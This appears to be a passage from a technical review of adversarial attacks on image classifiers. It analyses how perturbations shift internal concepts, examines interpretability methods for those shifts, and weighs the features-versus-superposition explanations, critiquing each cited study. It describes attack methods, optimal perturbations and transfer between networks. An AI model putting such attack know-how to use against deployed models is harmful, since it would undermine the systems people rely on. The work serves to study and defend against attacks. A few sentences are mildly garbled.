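The cosine between the original activation and the attacked one, measured at four depths in each network, fell slowly in the early layers and faster in the later ones. The decline was steepest in the deeper networks. With PGD and BIM, the cosine fell to nearly 0.2 in the last layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3. If two activations have the same length and a cosine of s, the shift between them is √(2 − 2s) times as long as either one. For s = 0.2, this is 1.26, so a perturbation that a person can hardly see can cause a shift longer than the original activation.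 The C&W attack caused smaller shifts. The patch attack's shifts were much like PGD's in the early layers but close to C&W's in the last ones.

Some of this growth is unavoidable, because a successful attack has to change the class scores and the last layers separate the classes. Replacing a photograph of an orange with one of a taxi should also change the last layers more than the first. We would need the same curves for random noise of equal size and for pairs of ordinary photographs to see what is special about attacks. Mikriukov and colleagues report neither, so it is unclear whether a cosine of 0.2 is lower than the cosine between two unrelated images.

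### Components that change and components that appear

They next asked whether an attack changes which components NMF finds in a layer. They ran NMF separately on the activations of the original and attacked images, then paired each component from the original images with the component from the attacked images that was active in the most similar image regions. They counted a component as changed if even its best match was poor.

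In the main example, the researchers attacked images of fire trucks to make ResNet-18 predict "taxi". The original and attacked images both had a component for windshields, but it highlighted different areas after the attack. BIM also produced a component that the researchers could not interpret and that only weakly matched any original component. The importance of a component for the bottom of the cabin changed from −7.61 to −24.97 with BIM and to −27.45 with C&W. Across all class pairs and networks, C&W changed the fewest components. In rare cases it changed none, though their importance could still change.

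However, the attack may not be the cause of a poor match. NMF generally doesn't have a unique solution, so running it separately on two halves of the same clean images would also give somewhat different components. Comparing the halves would give a good baseline, but the study does not report one. The consistent difference between C&W and the stronger attacks suggests that the attacks account for part of the change, but we can't tell how many of the "changed" components would have changed anyway.

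The comparison also identifies only the components that describe the two groups of images. To describe the change itself, Mikriukov and colleagues subtracted the activations and decomposed the resulting latent shifts.

### How many directions does the shift need?

They used PCA to measure how the variance of the shifts is spread across directions, treating each image position as a separate point. The table shows the share of the layer's components needed to capture 50% and 90% of the variance. The results for BIM were almost identical to those for PGD.

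| Network (components in the layer) | PGD, half | PGD, 90% | C&W, half | C&W, 90% | Patch, half | Patch, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (512) | 8.6% | 53.3% | 6.5% | 47.4% | 0.4% | 19.6% |
| SqueezeNet (512) | 8.9% | 53.3% | 9.4% | 53.9% | 0.9% | 25.8% |
| MobileNetV3 (960) | 3.8% | 35.7% | 2.3% | 26.5% | 0.7% | 17.9% |
| ResNet-18 (512) | 11.5% | 58.3% | 10.4% | 52.8% | 1.1% | 32.1% |
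| ResNet-50 (2,048) | 2.7% | 23.7% | 1.3% | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.6% |

Mikriukov and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude from these figures that a few meaningful directions make up the shift. Between 0.3% and 11.5% of the components account for half the variance, but it takes between 7.6% and 58.3% to account for 90%. The lowest values all come from the patch, which adds the same pattern to every image, so its shifts should be easy to summarize. For the imperceptible attacks, "few directions" reasonably describes half the variance, but not 90% of it in VGG-11, SqueezeNet or ResNet-18.

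The percentages also make the networks look more different than they are. With PGD, explaining half the variance takes between 36 and 59 components in all five networks, and explaining 90% takes between 273 and 485. ResNet-50 needs the most components to reach 90%, but they are the smallest percentage of its total because its layer is so wide. A shift with 485 components can't be summed up by a few concepts such as stripes and manes.

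If the variance were equal in all directions, explaining half of it would take half the components, so these shifts are clearly concentrated. But ordinary activations usually are too, which is why PCA is useful. Shifts caused by random noise, or by swapping one clean photograph for another, might give similar figures, but the study doesn't include these comparisons.

PCA has a further drawback here because it first subtracts the average shift. If an attack moved every activation by the same vector, one direction would describe the whole effect, but no variance would remain after the subtraction. The table therefore omits whatever all the shifts have in common, which is probably the part most relevant to the target class. The variance of a shift, like its length, is also a poor guide to its effect on the margin.

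### Replaying an attack along one component

A more direct test is to impose one component at a time and watch the prediction. Mikriukov and colleagues set the negative entries of the shifts to zero, ran NMF, and kept three components. They scaled each component m to length one and added its part of the shift to the original activation:

h + γ(Δh · m)m

They increased γ gradually from 0, which leaves the activation unchanged, to 1, which adds the component's full part of the shift. For comparison, they added the whole shift in the same way, as h + γΔh.

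The whole shift from PGD or BIM brought the network's confidence in the target class close to 100% at γ = 1. With C&W, confidence stayed lower, as expected from an attack that changes the image only as much as necessary, but it continued to rise as γ increased beyond 1. At least one of the three components always raised confidence in the target class and lowered confidence in the original class, though more slowly than the whole shift. Typically two did so, and the third supported the original class. Components from PCA had similar but weaker effects.

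This test of sufficiency is the strongest part of the study because the network's output depends on the result. The study does not test necessity, since it never removes one component from the shift to see whether the rest still cause the flip. It also reports no results for random directions or for components taken from unrelated attacks.

The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the components came from shifts that had already moved the activation toward the target class. If those shifts share any direction that raises the target's score, NMF is likely to recover it, and adding it back will raise the score again. A stricter test would extract the components from half of the images and apply them to the other half.

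Setting negative values to zero can also remove the main reason for a flip. In the zebra and horse example, suppose an attack shifts the activation by (0.2, −1.5), meaning slightly more stripes and much less mane. The margin of zebra over horse rises by 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.5 = 1.9, from −1 to 0.9, and the prediction becomes zebra. Setting the negative entry to zero leaves (0.2, 0), which raises the margin by only 0.4, so the prediction stays horse. An explanation based on the remaining entry would mention only stripes, even though the reduction in mane contributed 1.5 of the 1.9. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge this loss of information and suggest it as a reason why one component supports the original class.

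This version of NMF can therefore only partly represent the directions through which their attacks weakened the old class. We could avoid this by running NMF on the increases and decreases separately, or by using a method that allows both signs, such as the sparse shift autoencoder.

### Directions shared by attacks on the same class

Mikriukov and colleagues compared the NMF components from different attacks by cosine similarity, since a general description would be unlikely to work if each attack used unrelated directions. For the same pair of classes, the attacks often used similar directions. In ResNet-18, for example, one group of similar components for the attacks from "zebra" to "banana" included one each from PGD, BIM, C&W and the patch attack. Overall, the patch attack's components were the most distinct.

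They then fixed the target class and varied the original one. For ResNet-50 with "taxi" as the target, they used seven original classes and three attack methods, with three components for each combination, or 63 in total. Similar components formed two large groups of about 20 members each and several groups of about three. The large groups contained components from attacks that began from vehicles, animals and fruit. Other networks and target classes also had at least one large group.

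Seven original classes and three methods give 21 combinations, so a group of about 20 components could contain one from almost every combination. A group of three could be the same component found by all three methods for a single original class. If so, about two-thirds of the components are common to attacks targeting "taxi" from any original class, and the rest depend on what the picture originally showed. This would fit the idea that an attack adds something specific to the target and changes something specific to the original class, although the study doesn't check whether the groups divide this way.

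Mikriukov and colleagues call the shared directions target-specific. Their comparisons support the claim that the directions depend little on the original class, but to show that they are specific to the target, we would also have to compare attacks on different targets, such as "taxi" and "banana", and find lower cosines. Without that comparison, a large group could represent a direction that all attacks share. The cosines also need a baseline because NMF components have no negative entries. Two long vectors with random entries between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. Sparse components would have a lower baseline, but still above zero.

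The shared direction might be little more than the final linear layer's weight vector for "taxi" with its negative entries missing. It would then represent the class "taxi" as a whole, not a concept such as "yellow" or "has a roof sign". The ResNet-50 layer in this experiment is the last block before the network averages over image positions and computes the class scores with that linear layer. Any attack on "taxi" must raise the taxi score relative to the others, so its average shift needs a positive dot product with the difference between the taxi weights and those of the original class. Comparing the components with the weight vector would be an easy test.

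The study shows that attacks have a shared structure, and that parts of it can raise the target's score. It doesn't show which concepts those parts correspond to, because the components of the shifts in this part of the study are unnamed. The study covers only convolutional networks and targeted attacks. Mikriukov and colleagues list untargeted attacks, universal perturbations and other kinds of model as future work.

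### Can a sparse autoencoder describe an attacked image?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ordinary images, so their dictionaries may fail to describe attacked ones. In an appendix to their work on superposition, Stevinson and colleagues tested this on a 12-layer CLIP vision transformer, using ready-made SAEs that expand its 768 activation entries to 49,152 components. They generated 10,000 pairs of original and successfully attacked images, changing each pixel value by at most 2% of its range.

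They replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, one layer at a time, and ran the rest of the network on it. The table shows the resulting accuracy. Before any replacement, accuracy is 100% on the original images and 0% on the attacked ones, because they counted only successful attacks on correctly classified images.

| Images | No SAE | SAE at layer 2 | SAE at layer 5 | SAE at layer 8 | SAE at layer 11 |
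|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

In layers 2, 5 and 8, the reconstruction preserved nearly all the correct predictions and nearly all the successful attacks. This suggests that components learned from ordinary images can capture most of what an attack does, even at layer 2. The result is also consistent with the earlier point that an early layer must already contain the attack, even if a probe for a particular concept doesn't respond.

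That conclusion depends on how much of the activation the SAE replaced. A vision transformer has a separate activation for each image patch and one for the CLS token, which this model uses to produce its final output. Stevinson and colleagues use separate SAEs for the CLS token and the patches. If this test replaced only the CLS activation, then in the early layers the attack would still reach the output through the patches without passing through the SAE, and the high scores would be weak evidence of good reconstruction. At layer 11, the patches have almost no remaining effect on the output, and that is the layer where accuracy on original images fell.

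The 11% at layer 11 could mean that the SAE filters out part of the attack, as Stevinson and colleagues suggest. Its reconstruction error could also have pushed some images back across the decision boundary by accident, since the same SAE changed the prediction for 14% of the originals. Either way, a list of the components that changed at this layer may omit something that matters to the prediction. They measure reconstruction only by accuracy, so we don't know how the size of the error differs between original and attacked images.

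Stevinson and colleagues also compare how many components are active in original, attacked and noisy images, how strongly they respond, and how much the sets of active components overlap. They present these comparisons as histograms and call them preliminary. Random noise is the baseline that the study of convolutional networks lacked, and it changed only 2% of this model's predictions. But the comparisons don't identify the components by name, so they don show whether the attack added "sphere" or anything else. A natural next step would be to name the components that changed in attacked images but not in noisy ones, then reverse those changes one at a time to see which reversals restore the original prediction.

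### Is the change in the image or in the network?

All these methods read concepts from the attacked network. If "bed" appears there, the perturbation might have added a faint trace of a bed to the image, or it might only affect this network. A second network that was not used in the attack can help distinguish these two cases.

*What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in ConceptLens, a system built mainly to detect attacks and corrupted training data. ConceptLens passes the image and a sentence such as "an image of an airplane with its wings and body in the sky" to ALBEF, a separate model trained on images and text. It hides one word of the sentence at a time and records the probability ALBEF gives to the missing word. A fall in the probability of "sky" counts as a shift in that concept.

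In one test, Chang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to alter small airplane photographs from CIFAR-10 so that a convolutional network classified them as birds. This method takes a single PGD-like step, and here it could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. ALBEF's probability for "airplane" changed slightly, while its probabilities for "body" and "sky" changed more. The researchers conclude that the attacked network relies heavily on these two concepts to recognize airplanes.

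This doesn't follow, because ConceptLens doesn't measure anything inside the attacked network. The probabilities show how the perturbation affected ALBEF, which may use different concepts. A perturbation of this size can be visible in such a small picture, so "sky" may have changed just because a smooth blue area became grainy. Random noise of the same strength would be a suitable control. To support the conclusion, we would also have to measure how "body" and "sky" change in the attacked network, and then reverse those changes.

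More informatively, they compared strong and weak attacks by measuring how closely ALBEF matched each image to a phrase containing the class name. For attacks with changes of up to 16 steps, the matches for original and attacked images formed clearly separate distributions. For an attack that changed only three pixels, the distributions overlapped, although the attacked network still made the wrong prediction. At least in that case, the prediction could flip without a change of meaning that a second network could detect. When a sofa unit responds to an attacked image of a ski resort, it is therefore most likely because of how that particular network processes the pixels, not because the image contains a faint sofa.

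### Changes of concept without a flip

A perturbation can also change concepts without changing the prediction. This is easiest to study in models that must predict concepts before choosing a class. Some zero-shot classifiers, which recognize classes absent from their training data, predict a list of concepts for an image, such as stripes or a tail. They then compare this list, as a vector, with each class's own list and choose the class with the most similar direction. The concepts matter to the decision because the last step uses nothing else from the image.

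Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, attacked three recent models of this kind, each of which processes images with a different type of network. They used ordinary attacks on the class and also designed attacks on the concept predictions, including a mode that tries to keep the class the same. They report that all three models were vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

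A small example shows how both results are possible. Suppose the list for zebra is (1, 1), meaning stripes and a mane, and the list for horse is (0, 1). A prediction of (0.5, 1) has a cosine of 0.95 with zebra and 0.89 with horse, so the model chooses zebra. If an attack changes the prediction to (1, 0.1), the stripe value doubles and the mane value falls almost to zero, but the cosines are 0.77 for zebra and 0.10 for horse, so the model still chooses zebra. If the attack changes the original prediction to (0.3, 1), the stripe value falls by only 0.2, but the cosines become 0.88 for zebra and 0.96 for horse, so the model switches to horse.

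The larger change of concept has no effect on the class here, and the smaller one reverses it.

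## Why can a tiny change in pixels move concepts so far?

Mikriukov and colleagues found that a barely visible perturbation can move an activation in a late layer by more than the activation's own length. Researchers disagree about why. Some think images may contain faint patterns that predict the class. Others think a layer may pack many concepts into few dimensions, so that tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large change in one. A third possibility is that the network makes mistakes in training that correspond to nothing in real images.

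The answer helps determine whether a concept change under attack reflects something in the image or only something in the network. For example, the reading for stripes might rise because the perturbation contains a faint pattern that is also found in real zebra photographs. But if it rises only because other concepts overlap with stripes in the network, the image may contain nothing zebra-like.

### Predictive patterns that people can't see

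Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that a classifier uses any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. They define a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · φ(x) ] > 0

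where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

E[ min over δ of y · φ(x + δ) ] > 0

For example, suppose φ₁ measures visible stripes, is always +1 or −1, and agrees with the label for 90% of images. Its average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the perturbation can change φ₁ by at most 0.2, the average under attack is still 0.6. Now suppose φ₂ measures a faint texture and agrees with the label for 95% of images, so its average is 0.9. If the same perturbation can change φ₂ by 2, the average under attack is −1.1, so the texture indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the stripes.

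Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building new training sets from CIFAR-10. For one of them, they used a robust network, meaning one trained on adversarial examples. They recorded its last-layer activation for a training image x, then took an unrelated image and changed its pixels until its activation was close to that of x. The result, x_r, minimizes

‖f(x_r) − f(x)‖

and receives the label of x. When they trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, it did well on both ordinary and attacked test images. As a control, they built another set with the activations of a standard network. A network trained on that set was accurate on ordinary images but had almost no resistance to attacks. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on which patterns the training images contain, and not only on the training method.

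The better-known experiment trains a network on images with labels that look wrong:

1. Take an image of class y and choose a target class t, either at random or by a fixed rule.
2. Perturb the image slightly so that a standard network predicts t.
3. Label the perturbed image t, and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on this set and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

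Under a fixed rule, every dog might be labelled as the next class on the list. A network that learned from visible shapes would then mislabel ordinary dogs in the same way. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) quotes the original result for this version, where the new network classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned much of this ability from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain patterns that predict the target class in ordinary photographs.

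Their theory also explains why an attack on one network often works on another, an effect researchers call transfer. If two networks learn the same invisible patterns from the same data, changing those patterns will affect both.

### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran set out to find attacks that lack such patterns. He trained a ResNet-18 to attack, F, and ten more, F₁ to F₁₀, from different random starting weights. Instead of lowering only F's loss for the target class t, his attack minimizes

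L(F, x, t) + average of L(Fᵢ, x, y)

so that F predicts the target while the other ten still predict the true class y. He then repeated the relabeling experiment with a fixed rule. The table compares his attacks with PGD, first with a limit on the change to each pixel value and then with a limit on the total length of the perturbation.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Also fools a new network | Network trained on the attacks: correct labels | Network trained on the attacks: shifted labels |
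|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, pixel limit | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, pixel limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, length limit | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, length limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns show how often the new network gave ordinary test images their correct labels and how often it gave them the labels shifted by the rule. After Nakkiran's attacks, it learned almost only the visible rule. He concludes that PGD finds predictive patterns, but that many attacks without such patterns also exist.

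His method may exaggerate the contrast. The second term of the loss keeps target patterns out of the perturbation, but it also rewards any change that makes the other networks more confident in the true class. The perturbation may therefore add invisible evidence for that class, which would reinforce the visible rule and could hide weak evidence for the target. The high transfer of PGD and the near-zero transfer of his attacks are harder to dismiss.

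Nakkiran gives a simpler example in which the data has no invisible patterns. The task is to tell all-white squares from all-black ones, with pixel values near +1 or −1, a little pixel noise and 10% label noise. A linear classifier can solve this even when every pixel is changed by up to 0.9. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 squares until it reached 99.9% accuracy on them, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction for almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from fitting the mislabeled squares.

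Ilyas and colleagues accept these examples. They say they never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful pattern, and that attackers could still exploit the useful patterns if the other causes were fixed. They also point out that Nakkiran's attacks don't transfer to other models, and that training a model on them doesn't teach it to classify ordinary images. This fits their view that attacks transfer because different models learn the same patterns.

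Others question what the relabeling experiment measures. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimates that robust features account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random targets. PGD may make a dog slightly bluer when the target is an airplane, and a new network could learn from the color. The fixed rule guards against this because any faint visible cue for the target competes with much stronger visible cues for the original class. Ilyas and colleagues report that their networks learned the invisible association better than the visible one. In Nakkiran's runs with PGD, that was true under the length limit but not under the pixel limit.

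*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* offers another explanation. A network can learn to classify ordinary images from unperturbed pictures with wrong labels, if a trained network assigned those labels. The labels carry information about what the first network learned, as in distillation, where one network learns from another's outputs. On this reading, the relabeling experiment passes on the first network's knowledge and need not isolate a separate set of patterns in the data. But that knowledge still has to work on new photographs, so this explanation changes how to interpret the result more than it weakens the result.

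A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), objects to calling a pattern "useful" based on a single kind of training. It proposes measuring whether the pattern also helps networks that learn in other ways, and concludes that the patterns in adversarial examples aren't real features. This standard is stricter, but the original claim was about classifiers trained on labels, and a pattern can be useful to them without helping other networks.

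### How small overlaps add up

None of this work says how the network stores the patterns. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, develop an earlier suggestion that superposition causes the weakness, through interference. If an attacker changes the strength of each concept i by δᵢ, the reading of concept t along its own direction v_t changes by

Σᵢ δᵢ (vᵢ · v_t)

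even if concept t itself hasn't changed.

In ordinary use, this interference stays small because few concepts are present at once. If 20 other concepts are present at strength 1 and each overlaps with t by +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the false signal is typically about 0.04. A ReLU with a threshold of 0.1 would remove it. But suppose 10,000 concepts have overlaps of this size, and an attacker changes the strength of each concept by 0.01, choosing the signs so that all the contributions add up. The false signal is then 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, as large as if concept t had appeared at full strength. With random signs, the same changes would typically give a signal of only 0.01, which helps explain why random noise is much less effective than an attack.

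Gorton and Lewis argue that perturbations look like noise because the attacker changes many concepts that have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target.

If M concept directions of length one are spread evenly through a space of d dimensions, the activation can move by at most √(M/d) times the length of the change in concepts. This factor is 1 without superposition and 4 with 16 concepts per dimension, so a single layer amplifies the change only moderately. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the effect builds up because each layer passes its false signals to the next. Five layers that each multiplied the change by 4 would multiply it by 1,024 in total, but only if the false signals from each layer happened to match the overlaps in the next.

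### The best perturbation in a linear network

Stevinson and colleagues describe the mechanism exactly in a small artificial task. The input is a list of numbers divided into equal-sized groups, one for each class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. Since the rule is known, we can always tell whether a perturbation has fooled the network or changed the correct class.

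The network compresses the input x to an activation h = Wx, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes. Column vᵢ of the encoder W is the direction that input i contributes to the activation. All inputs of one class share nearly the same direction, so we can treat v_k as the direction of class k. The trained decoder turned out to be the transpose of the encoder, so the network scores class k as v_k · h.

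Adding δ to the input moves the activation by Wδ. The margin of class k over class j therefore changes by

(v_k − v_j) · Wδ = [Wᵀ(v_k − v_j)] · δ

For a perturbation of fixed length ε, this dot product is largest when δ points the same way as the vector in brackets. The best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε Wᵀ(v_k − v_j) / ‖Wᵀ(v_k − v_j)‖

By the paper's Proposition 1, the best attack changes input i in proportion to vᵢ · (v_k − v_j). If all class directions are at right angles, it changes only the inputs of classes j and k, but if they overlap, it also changes inputs unrelated to either class. For a decoder with different weight vectors w_k, the formula becomes Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

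A three-class example from Stevinson and colleagues shows that the amount of compression doesn't determine which inputs change. The example has two arrangements, and the encoder has rank 2 in both, meaning that its directions span two dimensions. The following directions reproduce their values for an attack from class 1 to class 2. Both arrangements have v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), so v₂ − v₁ = (−1, 1), but v₃ has a different position in each.

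| Input | Change if v₃ = (−1, −1)/√2 | Change if v₃ = (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Class 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Class 3 | 0 | −√2 |

In the second arrangement, the largest change is to the class that seems irrelevant. Suppose each class has one input and the starting point is (1, 0, 0), which is evidence only for class 1. The margin of class 2 over class 1 is −1 in both arrangements. In the first, the shortest perturbation that brings this margin to 0 is (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which has length 0.71. The new input, (0.5, 0.5, 0), has equal evidence for classes 1 and 2, so they should tie.

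In the second arrangement, a perturbation of (−0.25, 0.25, −0.35) is enough to make the scores for classes 1 and 2 equal. Its length is only 0.5, if we allow negative evidence. The new input still has three times as much evidence for class 1 as for class 2, but a slightly larger step makes the network predict class 2, producing a true adversarial example. The first arrangement isn't safe in general either, because an attack from class 1 to class 3 would also change the input of class 2, by −0.71 on the table's scale.

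Both perturbations move the activation from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), a latent shift of (−0.5, 0.5). With v₁ and v₂ as the dictionary, least squares describes this shift as 0.5 less of class 1 and 0.5 more of class 2. That is correct in the first arrangement, but in the second the two inputs changed by only half as much, and a change in class 3 produced the rest of the shift. Adding v₃ to the dictionary doesn't help, because sparse coding would then report 0.71 less of class 3 and no change in the other two, which uses the smallest total amount. Sparse coding assumes that few concepts changed, which is wrong for an attack that spreads its changes over every input.

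### Tests in small networks

Stevinson and colleagues compared the perturbations that PGD found with those their formula predicts. The average cosine was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random perturbations of the same length had an average cosine of 0.

This is weaker evidence for interference than it may seem. PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the margin. PGD's perturbations should therefore match the formula closely, and random ones poorly, whether or not the class directions overlap. The comparison confirms that the formula describes what PGD does, but it can't show that overlaps make the network vulnerable.

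Changing the overlaps between class directions is more informative. When the researchers gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between two of the other classes did not change that class's inputs. Both results follow from the algebra. If the class directions have equal length and are at right angles, the scores are the group sums that define the correct answer, so a perturbation that changes the prediction also changes the true class.

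*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), the preprint of the same work, reports a test whose result doesn't follow from how the task is defined. The researchers kept the activation at two dimensions and increased the number of classes from two to eight. At one perturbation size, accuracy under attack fell from 100% to 56.3%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed above 99%. The network's size was constant, so the fall came from packing more classes into the same space. This is strong evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability in this small setting.

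### Why attacks transfer between networks

The entries of the best perturbation depend only on dot products between directions, which stay the same when all the directions are rotated together. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the two networks have the same best attacks, even if their activations look completely different. Stevinson and colleagues prove this as their second proposition.

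Networks could come to share an arrangement because of correlations in the data. When evidence for two classes often appears together, an overlap between them causes frequent errors, so training tends to keep them apart. The researchers trained networks from different random starts on data with no correlations, with correlated pairs of classes, and with a cyclic pattern in which neighboring classes often appear together. As the correlations became stronger, the arrangements became more alike, and transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98%. (The preprint gives 18% and 94%.)

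The low figure may be the more interesting one, because all the networks learned the same classes from the same kind of data, yet attacks on one seldom fooled another. At least here, learning the same features is not enough for attacks to transfer, and how those features are arranged also matters. The experiment doesn't isolate the arrangement, because changing the correlations also changes which inputs the networks see, but the second proposition gives good reason to think the arrangement is responsible.

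This account is compatible with both sides of the earlier dispute. If the directions have length one, the formula always raises the target's own inputs by 1 − v_k · v_j and lowers those of the original class by the same amount. Every best attack in this network therefore contains some real evidence for the target, along with changes to unrelated inputs. A new network trained on the attacks could learn from that evidence, as in the relabeling experiment. Gorton and Lewis interpret that experiment similarly, suggesting that attacks combine fragments of computations that are useful on clean images. Nakkiran's attacks could instead exploit overlaps that exist only in the attacked network. This reading of his results is plausible, but nobody has measured the overlaps in his networks.

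### A vision transformer with a narrow layer

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and froze their weights. They then replaced the final classifier with a narrow linear layer, or bottleneck, followed by a second linear layer that computes the ten class scores. A bottleneck with fewer than ten dimensions should make the class directions overlap more.

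The preprint gives detailed results for bottlenecks of four widths. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images, the share of that accuracy that remains under PGD attacks at two limits on pixel change, and how often successful attacks transfer to networks trained from different random initializations.

| Width | Ordinary accuracy | Share kept, limit 0.01 | Share kept, limit 0.05 | Transfer, limit 0.01 |
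|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 61.7% | 4.9% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 67% | 69.6% | 6.7% | 44.6% |
| 5 | 76% | 77.0% | 9.3% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 81% | 81.8% | 10.5% | 42.1% |

Narrower bottlenecks made the networks more vulnerable, as the theory predicts. The class directions were also arranged similarly in different networks, with "cat" and "dog" close together, and attacks transferred most at the narrowest width. ResNet-18 showed the same trends. But a narrow bottleneck also makes the classifier less accurate, and a less accurate classifier probably has smaller margins even on the images it gets right. Dividing by ordinary accuracy doesn't correct for this, so some of the added vulnerability may come from smaller margins.

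The last row is the main difficulty for the theory. Ten classes can fit into ten dimensions without overlapping, yet an attack with the larger limit still removed almost 90% of the network's accuracy. The 2026 version reports accuracy under attack between 11.5% and 13.8% at every width. Most of the vulnerability in these experiments must therefore come from something other than crowding in the bottleneck. The cause may still be superposition, because the frozen layers below could hold many overlapping concepts, but the experiment neither measured nor changed the overlap there.

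In the preprint, the researchers also ran attacks designed for a bottlenecked network through the original transformer. The class scores changed in similar proportions, but not enough to flip the prediction. The bottleneck seems to strengthen an effect that the earlier layers already produce.

Not all such networks have the shared arrangement, either. The researchers repeated the experiment with a transformer that was first trained on millions of other images and reached almost 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its class directions were about equally far apart, and their order varied randomly between runs. The earlier arrangement probably came from mistakes the weaker networks shared, such as confusing cats with dogs.

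### A vulnerable network without superposition

The preprint also describes a network that is easy to attack although it stores its features at right angles. The network adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. Each number is entered as a list with a 1 in one position and 0s everywhere else. The network learns to represent a number a by sin(ω_k a) and cos(ω_k a) at about seven frequencies ω_k. Later layers combine these waves so that they reinforce one another only at the correct answer.

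PGD could change the answer to 0 + 0 with a perturbation of length 0.17. The perturbation contained waves at exactly the frequencies the network used, which distorted the sines and cosines passed to the later layers. The researchers used this knowledge to build an attack without gradients, which succeeded at a length of 0.22. Changing a single position required a length of 0.97, and random noise required 2.04. None of the attacks worked on networks that had learned other frequencies.

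Stevinson and colleagues call this weakness algorithmic brittleness because it comes from a calculation that needs precise values. Training with a guarantee against small perturbations raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 85% at one perturbation limit, but larger perturbations still fooled the network by distorting the same waves. The example shows that a network can be vulnerable to adversarial attacks without superposition. It's unclear how common this weakness is in image networks, since the attack fills in a list that normally contains a single 1, and an image has no comparable structure.

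Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that in 2023 Casper, who led the traffic-light experiment, doubted the link between superposition and adversarial examples. He thinks the evidence shows decisively that adversarial examples are features. If he is right, a network without overlaps would still be vulnerable as long as it relied on predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. The main experiments on superposition can't rule this out, because their artificial data contain no such patterns. They show that overlaps can be enough to cause vulnerability, but not that overlaps explain most attacks on networks trained on photographs.

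### Does robust training reduce superposition?

If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should make it store fewer overlapping features. Gorton and Lewis looked for this effect and also tested whether changing the amount of superposition changes vulnerability. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions with h = Wx and rebuilds them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). They measured superposition by the number of features stored per dimension. This is roughly ‖W‖²/20, since each stored feature has a direction of length close to one.

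Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by changing how often features were present. When features are rare, they seldom interfere, and the network stores more of them. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally increased with superposition, apart from a dip when the network stored features in opposite pairs. The data also differed between networks, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because inputs with fewer active features give an attacker less to exploit.

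They then trained the same kind of network on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. For data of the same sparsity, the robust networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the networks they compared directly, the average overlap was about twice as large without robust training. Many of the robust networks were also harder to attack than their superposition would suggest. The three-class example shows how this could happen, because two arrangements with equal compression can differ greatly in how easy they are to attack.

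Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in real networks, so they could test only the effect of robust training. They took ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of four sizes, including zero. They then trained SAEs on the networks' activations and compared reconstruction errors. When allowed the same number of active components, the SAEs had lower errors on the more robust networks. They take a lower error as a sign of less superposition, because fewer features are easier for an SAE to separate.

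Robust training could lower the error in another way that seems quite likely, though they could think of no alternative. A robust network may ignore fine textures that attackers could change, so its activations may vary along fewer directions. An SAE can rebuild such activations more accurately even if the feature directions were at right angles both before and after training. The network would then store fewer features, but it would never have had any superposition to reduce. Measuring how many dimensions the activations use in each network would help separate the two explanations.

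Gorton and Lewis also appear to make a mistake in describing the network. They give the widths of its four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. The mistake may be only a slip in the text, but it leaves the size of the SAEs uncertain, because each SAE has eight times as many components as its layer has dimensions. It possibly also leaves uncertain which network they studied.

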